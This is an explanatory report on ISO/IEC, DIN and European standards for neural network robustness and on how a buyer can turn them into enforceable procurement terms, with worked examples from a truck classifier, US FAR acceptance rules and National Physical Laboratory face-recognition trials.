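# Standards for neural network robustness and their use in procurement contracts: ISO/IEC 24029, ETSI and the European standards

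## Robustness, technical standards and enforceable contract terms

Neural network robustness is the ability of an AI system built on a neural network to maintain its level of performance when conditions change, such as when fog obscures a camera, a sensor degrades, or someone tampers with the input. International and European standards bodies have written documents on how to assess it. A buyer, such as a hospital or an army, may want to cite those documents in a contract to require robustness, and then needs to know whether the citation would be enforceable if the product fails. That depends partly on how neural networks fail and partly on much older rules for drafting standards and accepting goods.

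### What a classifier does, and what disturbs it

A neural network might sort aerial photographs into three classes: truck, bus and car. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The network multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the products, and repeats the operation through many layers until it has one score per class. It outputs the class with the highest score. A training program, not an engineer, set the weights by adjusting them over many labelled photographs until the outputs mostly matched the labels. The network therefore has no written rule for "truck" that an inspector could read and approve, so a buyer has to run it or analyse it mathematically to find out how it behaves.

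A perturbation is a specified change to an input. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists blur, rain and snow, changes in brightness, flipping and distortion during signal transmission as typical cases for images. Suppose a network scores a clear photograph of a truck 0.92 for truck and 0.05 for bus. Light fog might change the scores to 0.55 and 0.38, so the output would still be truck, while thicker fog might change it to bus. The fog isn't designed to cause an error. Across a thousand foggy photographs, the network gets some share wrong, and a tester can estimate that share by sampling.

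An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the network give a wrong output. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate whether slightly raising each of the 150,528 numbers in the image would lower the truck score, then shift every number by two or three units in the direction that lowers it. A person would not notice the change, but it can make the network classify the truck as a bus. An attacker without a copy can often find such a change by submitting many trial images and observing the outputs. An attacker who cannot alter the image file may still be able to cause an error by painting or covering the vehicle.

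Wang and colleagues, like the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 that they discuss, distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes to the data. Tests have to treat the two separately as well. A network that classifies 99 per cent of randomly noisy photographs correctly may still fail on almost every photograph that an attacker has prepared, because random noise hardly ever produces the particular combination of shifts that the attacker searches for. Attack tests are also limited. If an attack succeeds with shifts of three units, the network's safe margin on that photograph is certainly below three, but if an attack fails at two units, the tester learns little, since a better attack might succeed. Only a mathematical proof can establish a minimum safe margin.

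A test result means little without a domain, which is the set of inputs the network is supposed to handle, with stated limits on their attributes. For the truck classifier, these limits might be daylight, a camera height of 200 to 800 metres and visibility of at least two kilometres. The supplier's promise would then not cover a wrong output on a night photograph.

### What a standards document may contain

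The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish several kinds of document, only some of which may contain requirements to comply with. Their common drafting rules, *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021), set out the differences. An International Standard gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, is based on consensus, and may contain requirements. A technical specification may also contain requirements. ISO and IEC publish one when the subject is still developing or when support for a full standard is lacking. ISO explains that technical specifications are published for immediate use and to collect feedback, and that a standard may follow.

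A technical report collects information, such as a survey of the state of the art. Under the drafting rules, it may not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A product therefore cannot conform to a technical report or fail to conform to it, so a contract that requires "conformity" with one gives a tester nothing to check.

CEN, CENELEC and ETSI issue European standards, which carry the letters EN, and can also adopt ISO and IEC texts. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A product that meets it is presumed to conform to the law that the standard supports. Adopting a text does not raise its status, so the European version of the ISO/IEC technical report on neural network robustness is still a technical report. It contains no requirements, so it cannot provide a presumption of conformity. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl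 and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly calls it a harmonised standard, and a contract drafter could easily make the same mistake.

Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a supplier has to meet in full before claiming conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. In the rules' own examples, electrical connectors "shall" conform to the characteristics in a named standard, while their wiring "should" take account of the cable's diameter. A supplier can ignore every "should" and still truthfully claim conformity. A contract that asks only for compliance with a standard therefore obliges the supplier to meet only its "shall" sentences, unless the contract itself makes a recommendation binding, for example by stating that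 the supplier shall follow the recommendations in a named clause.

A requirement worded with "shall" can still be easy to meet. If a contract says that the supplier shall document its choice of robustness measure, a supplier with a fragile network can comply by writing a few truthful pages. ISO and IEC prefer requirements on performance to requirements on design. In their example, a committee writing a standard for tables should specify how stable and strong a table must be under test, and leave the number of legs and the material to the manufacturer. Similarly, the buyer of a classifier wants a requirement on how robust the network must be under test.

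Citing a draft standard in a contract is also risky, because the draft can still be changed or dropped. Under ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, a project starts with a proposal (stage 10) and preparation (20), followed by a committee draft. At the enquiry stage (40), national members vote for 12 weeks on a draft International Standard, or DIS. Approval requires 75 per cent of the members casting a vote (ISO, 2025). When voting closes, at code 40.60, the draft can go back to the committee, go to a new vote, be dropped, or move on as a final draft (50). Members vote on the final draft for another eight weeks before publication (60). These figures describe the procedure before 5 October 2026, the date ISO (2026) announced for a single rulebook for both organisations to take effect.

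The third part of ISO/IEC 24029, the series on neural network robustness, was still a draft in 2026. ISO/IEC (2025) issued the draft on 8 December 2025 with a warning that its text could change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. The project reached stage code 40.60 on 28 April 2026. A buyer can still use parts of such a draft, but the contract should give the draft's date, and both parties should keep a copy of that version.

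### How a contract gives a standard force

According to the ISO/IEC drafting rules, a standard does not impose any obligation by itself. The obligation comes from elsewhere, such as legislation or a contract that refers to the standard. The rules also exclude contractual matters from standards, including claims, guarantees and the covering of expenses. A robustness standard will therefore not contain the remedy for a failed delivery.

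The remedy is in procurement rules, and the American ones are public and detailed. *Part 46* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by US federal agencies, covers quality assurance. When a contract needs what the regulation calls a higher-level quality standard, the contracting officer, who signs for the government, fills in the standard's title, number, date and tailoring (any changes the buyer makes to it). In ISO and IEC documents, a dated reference points only to that edition and an undated one to the latest edition, so leaving the date out of a contract could lead to a dispute over which edition the supplier priced. None of the regulation's own examples of such standards concerns AI, and most are general quality-management systems such as ISO 9001 and its aerospace counterpart, AS9100.

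Acceptance is the act by which the government takes ownership of goods, or approves services, as performance of the contract. By accepting, the government acknowledges that they conform, so its position is strongest just beforehand. Under *Part 46*, the contracting officer should reject supplies that do not conform in all respects. The contractor ordinarily gets a chance to correct or replace them first, if the delivery schedule allows, and normally bears the cost. The usual clause for fixed-price supplies also lets the government charge the contractor for retesting. If the contractor cannot correct a "critical" or "major" fault within the schedule, the officer ordinarily must reject the supplies.

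For reasons of economy or urgency, an officer may accept faulty goods rather than reject them, after weighing, among other things, technical advice that the item is safe and will do its job. The officer must then amend the contract to obtain a fair price reduction or something else of value. In a conditional acceptance, the government takes the goods now, sets a date for the correction, and generally holds back enough money to pay for it. A notice of rejection must give reasons, and it must go out promptly because the law may in some cases treat a late notice as acceptance. After acceptance, the government can still rely on a warranty if the contract has one.

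If the truck classifier misses its threshold in fog by one percentage point, the fault could be "major" or "minor". A major fault will probably make the goods fail or materially reduce their usability for the intended purpose, while a minor one has little bearing on use. A one-point shortfall is surely minor in a tool that sorts archive photographs, but it may be major in one that cues a weapon operator. Supplier and buyer will predictably disagree about the classification, so they should settle it before signing the contract.

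The government's position is weaker when it buys off the shelf. For commercial products, agencies rely on the contractor's existing quality assurance instead of doing their own testing before the goods are tendered, unless customary practice in that market includes inspection during production. However, no contract may preclude the government from inspecting, and a contract can reserve specialised tests to the government, such as ballistic tests and simulated service tests. Trained neural networks also closely fit the *Part 46* category of "complex" items, whose quality characteristics are not wholly visible in the end item and require precise measurements and tests during production.

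The American wording is changing. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), reports that virtually all federal agencies have adopted replacement texts while the formal rulemaking continues. Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) lists a final group of proposals as still to come. The replacement for this part, in the *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the duty to ensure that agencies reject nonconforming supplies, but uses "must" where the older text uses "shall". ISO and IEC forbid that substitution in their own documents, where "must" refers only to outside constraints such as a law of nature. A drafter who copies sentences from both sources into one contract should pick one word for duties and define it.

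### Five parts of an enforceable clause

No buyer could safely reject a delivery on the basis of the clause "The classifier shall be robust to adverse weather and to adversarial attack", even though it uses the word "shall". The ISO/IEC drafting rules require objectively verifiable criteria for a requirement and prohibit phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective. "Robust" on its own is subjective in the same way. The ISO/IEC definition of robustness does not make the clause verifiable, because it covers performance "under any circumstances", which no test can cover.

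Tamponi and colleagues analyse robustness by asking what is robust and what it is robust to. They build on the philosophers Timo Freiesleben and Thomas Grote, who treat robustness as a relation between a target, the things that modify it, a domain and a tolerance threshold. These four elements are enough to define a measurable property, but an enforceable contract clause must also name who measures it and what follows from the result.

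1. The property, meaning the aspect of performance that must hold up. "Accuracy" may be the wrong choice. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, where letting harmful material through is the worse error, with the detection of shoplifters, where a shop may put up with false alarms in order to miss fewer thieves. For the truck classifier the property could be the share of real trucks that it labels as trucks.

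2. The domain and the perturbations. "Adverse weather" has to become, say, fog with visibility between two and five kilometres, in daylight, from stated camera heights. For attacks the clause has to state how far the attacker may alter the image and whether the attacker has a copy of the network.

3. The measure and the threshold. A floor of 90 per cent in fog is a different promise from a loss of at most five points compared with clear weather, because a network that is poor in clear weather can keep the second promise while breaking the first.

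4. The test procedure, who runs it, and how the result is decided. If the threshold is 90 per cent and the test uses 1,000 photographs, a network whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent will score below the line nearly half the time, by luck of the draw. The clause has to state whether the raw score decides or whether there is an allowance for chance, and who holds the test photographs until the day.

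5. The consequence of failure: rejection, correction and a second test at the supplier's cost, a price reduction by a stated formula, or a sequence of these.

The fourth part will usually be the hardest to fill. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 400 papers and 15 standards up to 2023, and still listed standardised certification procedures and effective benchmarks for robustness among the field's needs. A buyer who cannot point to an agreed test has to write one or pay a laboratory to do so. ISO/IEC acknowledge that specifying by performance can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing, and they bar their committees from specifying a product's stability or reliability if no known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. By that rule, a contract should never include "robust against all attacks", but it can include "robust against this attack, with shifts of up to two units,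 on these photographs".

Once the clause names the fog and the attack, the supplier can tune the network to those and neglect everything else. The drafting rules contain a similar caution, that a performance requirement must not leave out important features by accident. The buyer can reduce this risk by keeping the test photographs secret and listing more perturbations, though each addition lengthens testing. More general language does not help, because the supplier can neglect everything under a general clause too, and the buyer will find it harder to prove.

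The other fallback is to ask only for information. For most complex items, ISO and IEC think it impractical to specify performance exhaustively and prefer a list of performance data supplied with the product, except where health and safety are at stake. Such data can help a buyer choose between bidders, but it gives the buyer no ground for rejecting the product unless the contract makes one of the figures a threshold.

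Since the rules keep remedies out of ISO and IEC documents, an ISO/IEC standard can supply at most the first four parts. The texts that might supply them, and the legal texts around them, are these:

- March 2021: ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report with an overview of methods for assessing robustness, which became a European document in 2023.
- May 2021: *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, ninth edition, the drafting rules.
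- July 2023: ISO/IEC 24029-2, an International Standard on formal methods, which try to prove robustness mathematically.
- 2024: the EU's AI Act, whose Article 15 asks for an appropriate level of robustness in high-risk AI systems.
- December 2025: ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft standard on statistical methods.
- March 2026: Part 46 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, in the edition effective from 13 March.

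There are also ETSI's European standard on AI security (EN 304 223), the European standards being prepared for Article 15, and armed forces' acquisition rules.

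## ISO/IEC TR 24029-1: the overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), or TR 24029-1, is a 31-page technical report from March 2021 and the first part of the ISO/IEC series on neural network robustness. SC 42, the AI subcommittee of the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, wrote it to give background on existing ways of assessing robustness, because methods for validating ordinary software do not always work for neural networks, which are hard to explain and sometimes behave unexpectedly. CEN approved the text for Europe on 17 December 2023. According to the foreword of CEN/CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took over the ISO/IEC text, so a buyer who cites the European edition gets the same content.

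### "Under any circumstances"

SC 42 defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, the document mainly deals with changes in the input data, but the wording also allows for other circumstances, such as hardware failure. Wang and colleagues found the same phrase in the drafts of two other ISO/IEC standards, one on AI terminology and one on the quality of AI systems. The quality draft replaces "ability" with "degree", which suggests a measurable quantity, but keeps "any circumstances".

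No finite test could establish robustness in this sense. The truck classifier takes in 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of different images it could receive has more than 362,000 digits. A test on a billion photographs would cover practically none of them. Sampling normally gets round this problem, but it requires a defined population, and "any circumstances" does not define one. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, but someone has to specify the set first. SC 42 acknowledges later in the document that the inputs in a test are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about performance.

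Taken literally, every product on the market would also fail the definition, because no classifier can detect trucks when the lens is covered. A buyer who rejected a delivery for that reason would probably lose the dispute and would have no narrower reading of the contract to fall back on.

The phrase "its level of performance" is also a problem, because a network that finds only 60 per cent of trucks, whether in clear weather or in fog, has maintained its level of performance.

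SC 42 comes closer to a testable description when it describes robustness properties as the degree to which a system performs with atypical data, as opposed to the data expected in normal operation. A buyer can use this description after specifying which data are typical. For the truck classifier, clear daylight might be typical and fog with visibility between two and five kilometres atypical.

### Six steps and a testing protocol

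The core of TR 24029-1 is a workflow for finding out how robust a network is. It has six steps:

1. State the robustness goals. The assessors decide what to test, which metrics to use and which criteria will settle the matter. Stakeholders may then approve those criteria.
2. Plan the tests. The assessors choose the methods, set up the test environment, plan the data collection and fix the ranges of the data, including the edge cases.
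3. Conduct the tests, in the real world, in simulation or in a mixture of the two.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
5. Interpret the analysis so that it can inform a decision.
6. Decide whether the system has met the test objective, using the criteria from step 1.

Step 2 produces a testing protocol. It sets out the reasons for testing, the objectives, the test design, the proposed analysis, the methods, and how the assessors will run, monitor and record the work. For the truck classifier, the objective might be to check whether the network still labels 90 per cent of trucks correctly in fog. The design would give the number of photographs and how the testers obtained them, and the proposed analysis would show how they will turn 1,000 labels into one verdict. For more detail on a protocol's contents, SC 42 refers readers to a demanding model, the clinical investigation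 plan as defined in ISO 14155, the standard for trials of medical devices on people. Medical researchers write this plan before they enrol patients, partly so that nobody can choose a more flattering outcome measure once the data are in.

SC 42 also gives an example of a badly stated goal for step 1: that the network has to be robust to inputs "dissimilar" to its training data. Whether a network meets this goal depends on which inputs the tester picks, so a supplier and a buyer could each run an honest test and reach opposite results. If the truck classifier was trained on photographs of German roads, then photographs of Polish roads and sonar images are both dissimilar, but it may handle the photographs well and will be useless on the sonar images.

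The subcommittee's improved version keeps the sentence and adds that the inputs come from the same domain and may be physically realisable or hypothetical, and that the assessors can use the metrics in a particular subclause. This would make a poor contract term, although SC 42 calls it well defined and it may be for planning research. It doesn't limit the domain, set a threshold or choose among the several metrics it offers. The subclause covers only interpolation, in which a network outputs a quantity such as a temperature, and lists measures such as the root mean square error. A classifier outputs labels, so a buyer who copied the example for the truck classifier would get measures that don't fit it.

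### What happens after a failed test

If the system misses the objective at step 6, the assessors analyse the process and return to whichever earlier step needs work. For example, they might add robustness goals, modify or add metrics, consider other aspects to measure, or plan the tests again. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 does not include retraining the network among its examples.

That makes sense for a development team, because a failed test often shows that the team measured the wrong thing and needs a better metric. In an acceptance test, the same freedom would let the supplier change the requirement after seeing the result. Suppose the classifier labels 84 per cent of trucks correctly in fog, against a threshold of 90 per cent. The supplier proposes going back to step 1 and measuring accuracy over trucks, buses and cars together, where the classifier scores 91 per cent because cars are easy to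 classify. If the contract only required the supplier to follow the workflow in TR 24029-1, the supplier has complied. It could even argue that the assessment isn't finished, since the workflow doesn't end in a rejection.

Retesting an unchanged network is no safer for the buyer. A network that really finds 88 per cent of trucks will reach 90 per cent on a random set of 200 photographs a little more than one time in five. Over three fresh sets, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once.

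A contract can keep the loop but limit which steps the parties can return to. The parties fix the goals, metrics and criteria when they sign. If the network fails, the supplier corrects it and returns to step 3, for a stated number of retests on unseen photographs. The parties can change a goal only by negotiating an amendment. American procurement rules also require an amendment when the government accepts faulty goods.

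The contract also needs a deadline for the correction, because a neural network is harder to correct than an ordinary program. SC 42 warns that errors such as those from adversarial examples are not simple to fix and that the known countermeasures are only partly effective. Retraining also adjusts weights throughout the network, so a supplier that improves the results in fog may worsen them in clear weather. The retest should therefore repeat the whole test programme, including the parts the network passed the first time.

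### Three classes of method

TR 24029-1 sorts the methods for step 2 into three classes according to the question an evaluator can answer with each.

| Class | Question about the system | Question when conditions change | Example for the truck classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Does a measured property reach its target? | How much does the measured value change? | What share of 1,000 foggy photographs of trucks does it label "truck"? |
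| Formal | Can the evaluator prove the property over the whole domain of use? | Do the new conditions still lie within the domain where the proof holds? | Does the label stay the same for every brightness change of up to two units? |
| Empirical | Does the property hold in the scenario that the evaluator tried? | Does it hold in other scenarios? | Do analysts on an exercise find the labels good enough to work with? |

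Statistical and empirical methods both rely on observation, but SC 42 distinguishes them by reproducibility. A statistical method yields a reproducible measure on a specified dataset. An empirical method relies on experiment, observation and expert judgement. Part of the assessment is subjective, so another team may not get the same result. The subcommittee therefore thinks evaluators usually need both.

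Formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof, are especially suited to assessing stability, the extent to which the output changes when the input varies. A stable network can still perform badly. For example, one that labels every photograph "truck" is perfectly stable but useless. SC 42 treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness because it makes the output more predictable, but notes that a system can have either property without the other.

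The subcommittee acknowledges that nobody currently uses any of these methods to assess robustness as a whole. Each gives a partial indicator, and the evaluator has to combine them, but TR 24029-1 contains no formula for doing so. If the classifier passes the fog test and has a proof covering small changes in brightness, but every analyst who tries it finds it frustrating, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether it is robust. A contract that uses several methods should therefore state whether the product must pass all of them, and which result prevails if they conflict.

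### The choices behind a statistical result

A statistical assessment requires four choices, and a supplier who makes them alone can influence the result through each one.

The evaluator first needs test data, measured or simulated, that cover the conditions of interest. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states that no general method exists for assessing whether a dataset is relevant, and that the decision often rests on human judgement. Some techniques can support that judgement, for instance by comparing how the network represents the data internally, but they can't replace it. A supplier whose classifier fails on the buyer's foggy photographs can therefore reply that they don't resemble the fog where the system will fly, and the buyer has no standard calculation to refute this. The practical answer is for both parties to agree before the test on the photographs, or on a rule for collecting them and a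 named person who settles disputes about it.

The contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, shows an annex on data perturbation with headings for seven image perturbations: homogeneous noise, brightening, vibration and rotation, atmospheric turbulence, blurring, blooming (light spilling over from overexposed pixels) and smear (bright streaks that some sensors produce). It also lists attacks through sound, including ultrasound. Vibration and turbulence are relevant to an airborne camera. Fog, rain and snow have no heading of their own, so a buyer who cares about weather has to specify those conditions separately.

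The evaluator then chooses a model setting, such as the numerical precision of the weights. Suppliers often round the weights so that a network can run on a small onboard computer, and the rounding can change its outputs. If the supplier tests the full-precision version on a server but delivers the rounded version, the certificate covers a different product from the one delivered. The contract should require testing of the delivered version on the delivered hardware.

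A metric can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. Suppose a test set contains 950 cars and 50 trucks. A network that labels every object a car is 95 per cent accurate but identifies no trucks. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on each class, is 50 per cent. TR 24029-1 describes this measure and more than a dozen others, but recommends none for any particular use. It also describes the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each label to each kind of object. A buyer can see from this table that the network is labelling trucks as cars.

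Finally, the evaluator needs a way to decide whether the system is robust. SC 42 describes measuring performance on a reference dataset and again on data from the changed conditions, and counting the system as robust if the drop is "sufficiently low". The user decides how low, since the subcommittee regards robustness goals as specific to each case. The part of the series on statistical methods covers how to allow for chance.

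### Field trials, later review and benchmarks

TR 24029-1 covers three kinds of empirical method: field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking. A field trial tests a new system in the situations it is intended for, including both the surroundings and how people use it, possibly with a restricted group of users. The Russian edition, ГОСТ Р's *Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), reproduces the bibliography, which includes entries on automated border gates at Stansted airport, a robot in a railway station, advice on spraying winter wheat in Ireland, and a deep-learning system that screened for diabetic eye disease in clinics. Field trials are an old practice that SC 42 has borrowed for neural networks, and some entries are older, such as the 1996 trials of a telephone service for rail information and of voice-activated home banking.

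A British test of police face recognition is a good example of the work involved. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the NEC NeoFace software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. In live operation, a camera films people in a street, and the software compares each face with a watchlist and raises an alert if the match score passes a set threshold. NPL agreed its test strategy in April 2022 and collected data that July and August, alongside five real police deployments in London and Cardiff.

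The testers sent their own participants into the crowd. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which reuses the footage, describes 401 people aged 12 to 76, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, who were each told to walk past the cameras ten times. Staff scanned the barcodes on their badges on each walk, so NPL knew who had passed and when. The police left these people off the real watchlists to avoid disturbing the operation. NPL later replayed the video through the software, using test watchlists that included them and up to 178,000 other faces.

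Mansfield reports that, at its default threshold, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time. With 10,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one in 6,000 passers-by who were not on it. That fell to about one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. Over four deployments, earlier versions averaged a recognition rate of 72 per cent and a false alert rate of one in 1,000.

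The recognition rate ranged from 83 to 94 per cent depending on the environment. If a contract had required 90 per cent "in operational conditions", the same software would have failed on the combined data, passed in the most favourable environment and failed by seven points in the least favourable. All the collection days were bright and sunny, so the trial does not show how the software performs in rain or low light.

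Field conditions also make causes hard to separate. The recognition rate was 83 per cent for people under 20 and 90 per cent for everyone else. But all the under-18s had come on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of shorter ones. NPL attributed the lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding. If a contract promised equal performance across age groups, this trial could not settle a dispute between supplier and buyer over whether the crowd or the software was to blame.

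When NPL gave the same software still photographs to search against 178,400 images, the software ranked the right person first every time. Those searches did not apply a match threshold, so the results aren't exactly comparable with those from the street, but a buyer who had seen only the 100 per cent figure would not have known that adults in a crowd can hide teenagers. A test on stored data can only include difficulties that someone thought of or happened to record. This is the main reason to pay for field evidence, even though it is expensive and messy.

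Such evidence is usually criticised for being hard to repeat. Two analysts may disagree about whether a label was "satisfactory", and the same analyst may be stricter after sleeping badly. The crowd and the light will also differ from one test to the next. NPL dealt with much of this by recording everything and replacing judgement with barcodes, so that anyone with the footage could run the test again. This meant measuring the software alone, without the police officers who look at an alert and decide whether to act on it. A buyer who wants to know how well the officer and the software perform together has to include human judgement and accept a less repeatable result.

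A contract can base acceptance on the recorded, scored part of a trial. Users' opinions can lead to a milder step, such as requiring the supplier to investigate and reply in writing. They can also count towards acceptance if the parties agree on a panel, a scoring sheet and a rule for disagreements.

In a posteriori testing, people judge the outputs after the system has produced them. This suits tasks for which nobody can list the right answers beforehand. In a separate technical report on testing AI-based systems, ISO/IEC (2020) calls this the test oracle problem. Testers struggle to determine the expected result, so they can't tell whether a test has passed. Machine translation is the classic case, since a sentence has many good translations. The bibliography of TR 24029-1 lists work on evaluating machine translation from 1979 onwards, including the paper that introduced BLEU, a formula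 that scores a translation by its overlap with human reference translations. The formula gives the same score every time, and another cited paper examines whether its scores match readers' judgments.

For the truck classifier, analysts could go through a month of logged photographs and mark the trucks that the network missed. The results would come too late for acceptance, but they could support a warranty claim if the contract specifies how many misses count as a defect and requires someone to keep the logs.

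A benchmark is a fixed dataset and scoring method for comparing different products. Wang and colleagues note that researchers often use benchmarks to assess robustness to unintended changes, and that this approach depends on benchmarks being widely recognised in the field. NPL's street footage has since become a benchmark of sorts, with published results, although the data are for British law enforcement to use. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) used the dataset to evaluate the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database, and in March 2026 it reported on live recognition with Corsight's Apollo 4.

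Corsight's software recognised 89 per cent, the same as NEC's. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 5,700. False alerts rise roughly in proportion to the length of the list, so NEC's rate for a list that long would be about one in 3,300. This difference is based on very few people. Against the full set of around 180,000 faces, seven of the walkers set off false alerts with NEC's software and three with Corsight's. Each product also has its own scale for the match threshold, and changing the threshold changes both the recognition rate and the false alert rate. The bibliography of TR 24029-1 includes a 2018 paper on why rankings in biomedical image competitions should be interpreted with care, and comparing these two products requires the same care.

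The Corsight results also varied with the place and day, from 84 per cent in Oxford Street on 7 July to 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July, and National Physical Laboratory analysts found that chance was unlikely to explain the difference. Two companies' products therefore showed a similar spread on the same footage. A buyer should expect similar variation from any camera-based system and set a threshold for each condition, in addition to any overall average.

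ISO and IEC have not settled how to grade AI products by benchmark. Their 2024 committee draft, *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, was still meant to examine whether graded benchmarking is feasible. A contract can name a benchmark, its version and the required score, but the score will only describe performance on that benchmark's data. A high rank on a public set of holiday photographs is weak evidence of how well an aerial classifier will perform in Baltic fog.

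### What a contract can take from it

TR 24029-1 supplies only fragments of the five parts of an enforceable clause. For the property, it lists metrics and leaves the choice to the reader. For the domain and the perturbations, it gives examples such as blur and turbulence but does not set limits for a particular product. It contains no thresholds. NPL also had to look elsewhere for one, and used College of Policing guidance that suggests keeping false alerts below one in 1,000 in most operations. For the test procedure, TR 24029-1 provides the six steps and outlines a protocol but does not specify who runs the test. A failed test leads back into the workflow, and the contract must specify any other consequence.

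ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, and its six-step workflow only describes what assessors typically do. The contract clause "The supplier shall comply with ISO/IEC TR 24029-1" therefore obliges the supplier to do very little. A supplier could state a modest goal, test the network on a few dozen easy photographs, write up the six steps and claim compliance.

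The most useful part of the technical report for a buyer is the protocol, whose headings can be copied into a contract clause. The clause would require the supplier to deliver, by a stated date before the test, a document covering the reasons for the tests, their objectives and design, the methods, the planned analysis, and the arrangements for running, monitoring and recording them. The contract creates this duty, so the status of the technical report does not matter. The clause should also state the threshold, who will do the testing and the consequence of failure, which the headings do not cover.

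The buyer also has to control the protocol's contents, since a supplier that writes its own will choose tests it expects to pass. Either the buyer writes the protocol, or the contract gives the buyer a right to approve it and bars later changes without both signatures. The NPL trial is a sensible model for the order of events, because the testers agreed the strategy about three months before they filmed anyone and fixed the level of statistical significance before they analysed the results. Complete test records let a buyer send the prompt, reasoned notice of rejection that the American rules require.

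## ISO/IEC 24029-2: proving robustness with formal methods

The second part of the series is a full International Standard, so it can contain requirements. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is a 23-page document on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. SC 42 wrote it with JTC 21, the European committee on AI. In their view, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. Proof is useful, according to ISO/IEC's original proposal for the project, because a network's performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others, and nobody can test every input.

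A formal assessment has three steps. The assessors model the network mathematically, write the requirement as a mathematical statement, and run a method that ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample is an input for which the requirement fails, so anyone with the network can check it by running the network on that input. A buyer who accepts a proof has to trust the program that produced it.

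### Domains, and local and global properties

To illustrate a domain, ISO/IEC describe a face-capture system that needs faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70 per cent of the face visible. Its performance drops when the camera is more than 30 degrees above the face or 20 degrees below it. A buyer could write limits like these directly into a contract.

A verifier, the program that searches for the proof, works on the numbers that enter the network. A condition such as "visibility of at least two kilometres" does not specify which values each of the truck classifier's 150,528 inputs can take. ISO/IEC therefore suggest checking environmental changes through "proxy specifications"; for example, a range of brightness values could represent changing light. The proof then covers the proxy, and somebody still has to judge how well the proxy matches the real conditions.

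A local robustness property concerns one sample input and the inputs close to it. In the ISO/IEC example, the network correctly classifies an image as a car and must give the same label to every version of that image rotated by up to 5 degrees in either direction. A tester who tried every tenth of a degree would check 101 images and could still miss a failure at 2.37 degrees, whereas a proof covers every angle in the range. However, ISO/IEC point out that the guarantee does not extend to any other sample.

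For the truck classifier, a proof for shifts of up to two units in every input can cover 5 to the power of 150,528 images, a number with about 105,000 digits. But a photograph taken a second later, when the aircraft has moved, will usually fall outside the proof because thousands of its inputs will differ by more than two units. Each proof covers small variations of only one photograph, so a test set of 1,000 photographs needs 1,000 proofs.

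A global property holds for all possible inputs. Assessors can write one when each input has a meaning of its own, as in an aircraft collision avoidance system, where they can set valid ranges for distances and speeds. A single pixel's brightness has no such meaning, and nobody can write down which combinations of 150,528 brightness values show a truck.

### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

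Stability is how far the output stays the same when the inputs change. An assessor can ask a closed question, such as whether the label stays the same for every shift of up to two units, or an open one, such as how large the shift can be before the label changes. An acceptance test needs a closed question, while an open one is suited to comparing bidders. ISO/IEC recommend stability for classification and other decisions if the assessor already knows the expected output. A contract should also require the correct label, because a useless network can be perfectly stable.

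Sensitivity is how much the output varies, and it suits networks that output a quantity. If a network estimates how many flying hours an engine bearing has left, a buyer might require that a 5 per cent error in one sensor reading never changes the estimate by more than 20 hours.

Relevance is the ranking of inputs by importance. For a vehicle classifier, an assessor might check whether the most influential pixels lie on the wheels. A truck classifier that responds to the road beneath the truck would fail this check, even if its labels were stable. ISO/IEC 24029-2 recommends relevance for tasks that a person could also do, because it can show that a network performs well for the right reasons. It also warns that experts may disagree, since two networks can rank the inputs very differently and both be acceptable. It suggests agreeing on a way to resolve conflicts, such as a vote, but a buyer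 would have trouble defending a rejection based on a split vote.

Reachability applies to a network that controls something over many steps. The assessor checks whether the system can enter a set of failure states, such as a mid-air collision, or whether it can reach a goal. This requires a model of the environment that gives the next state after each action. The result is a yes or no in a deterministic environment and a probability in a random one.

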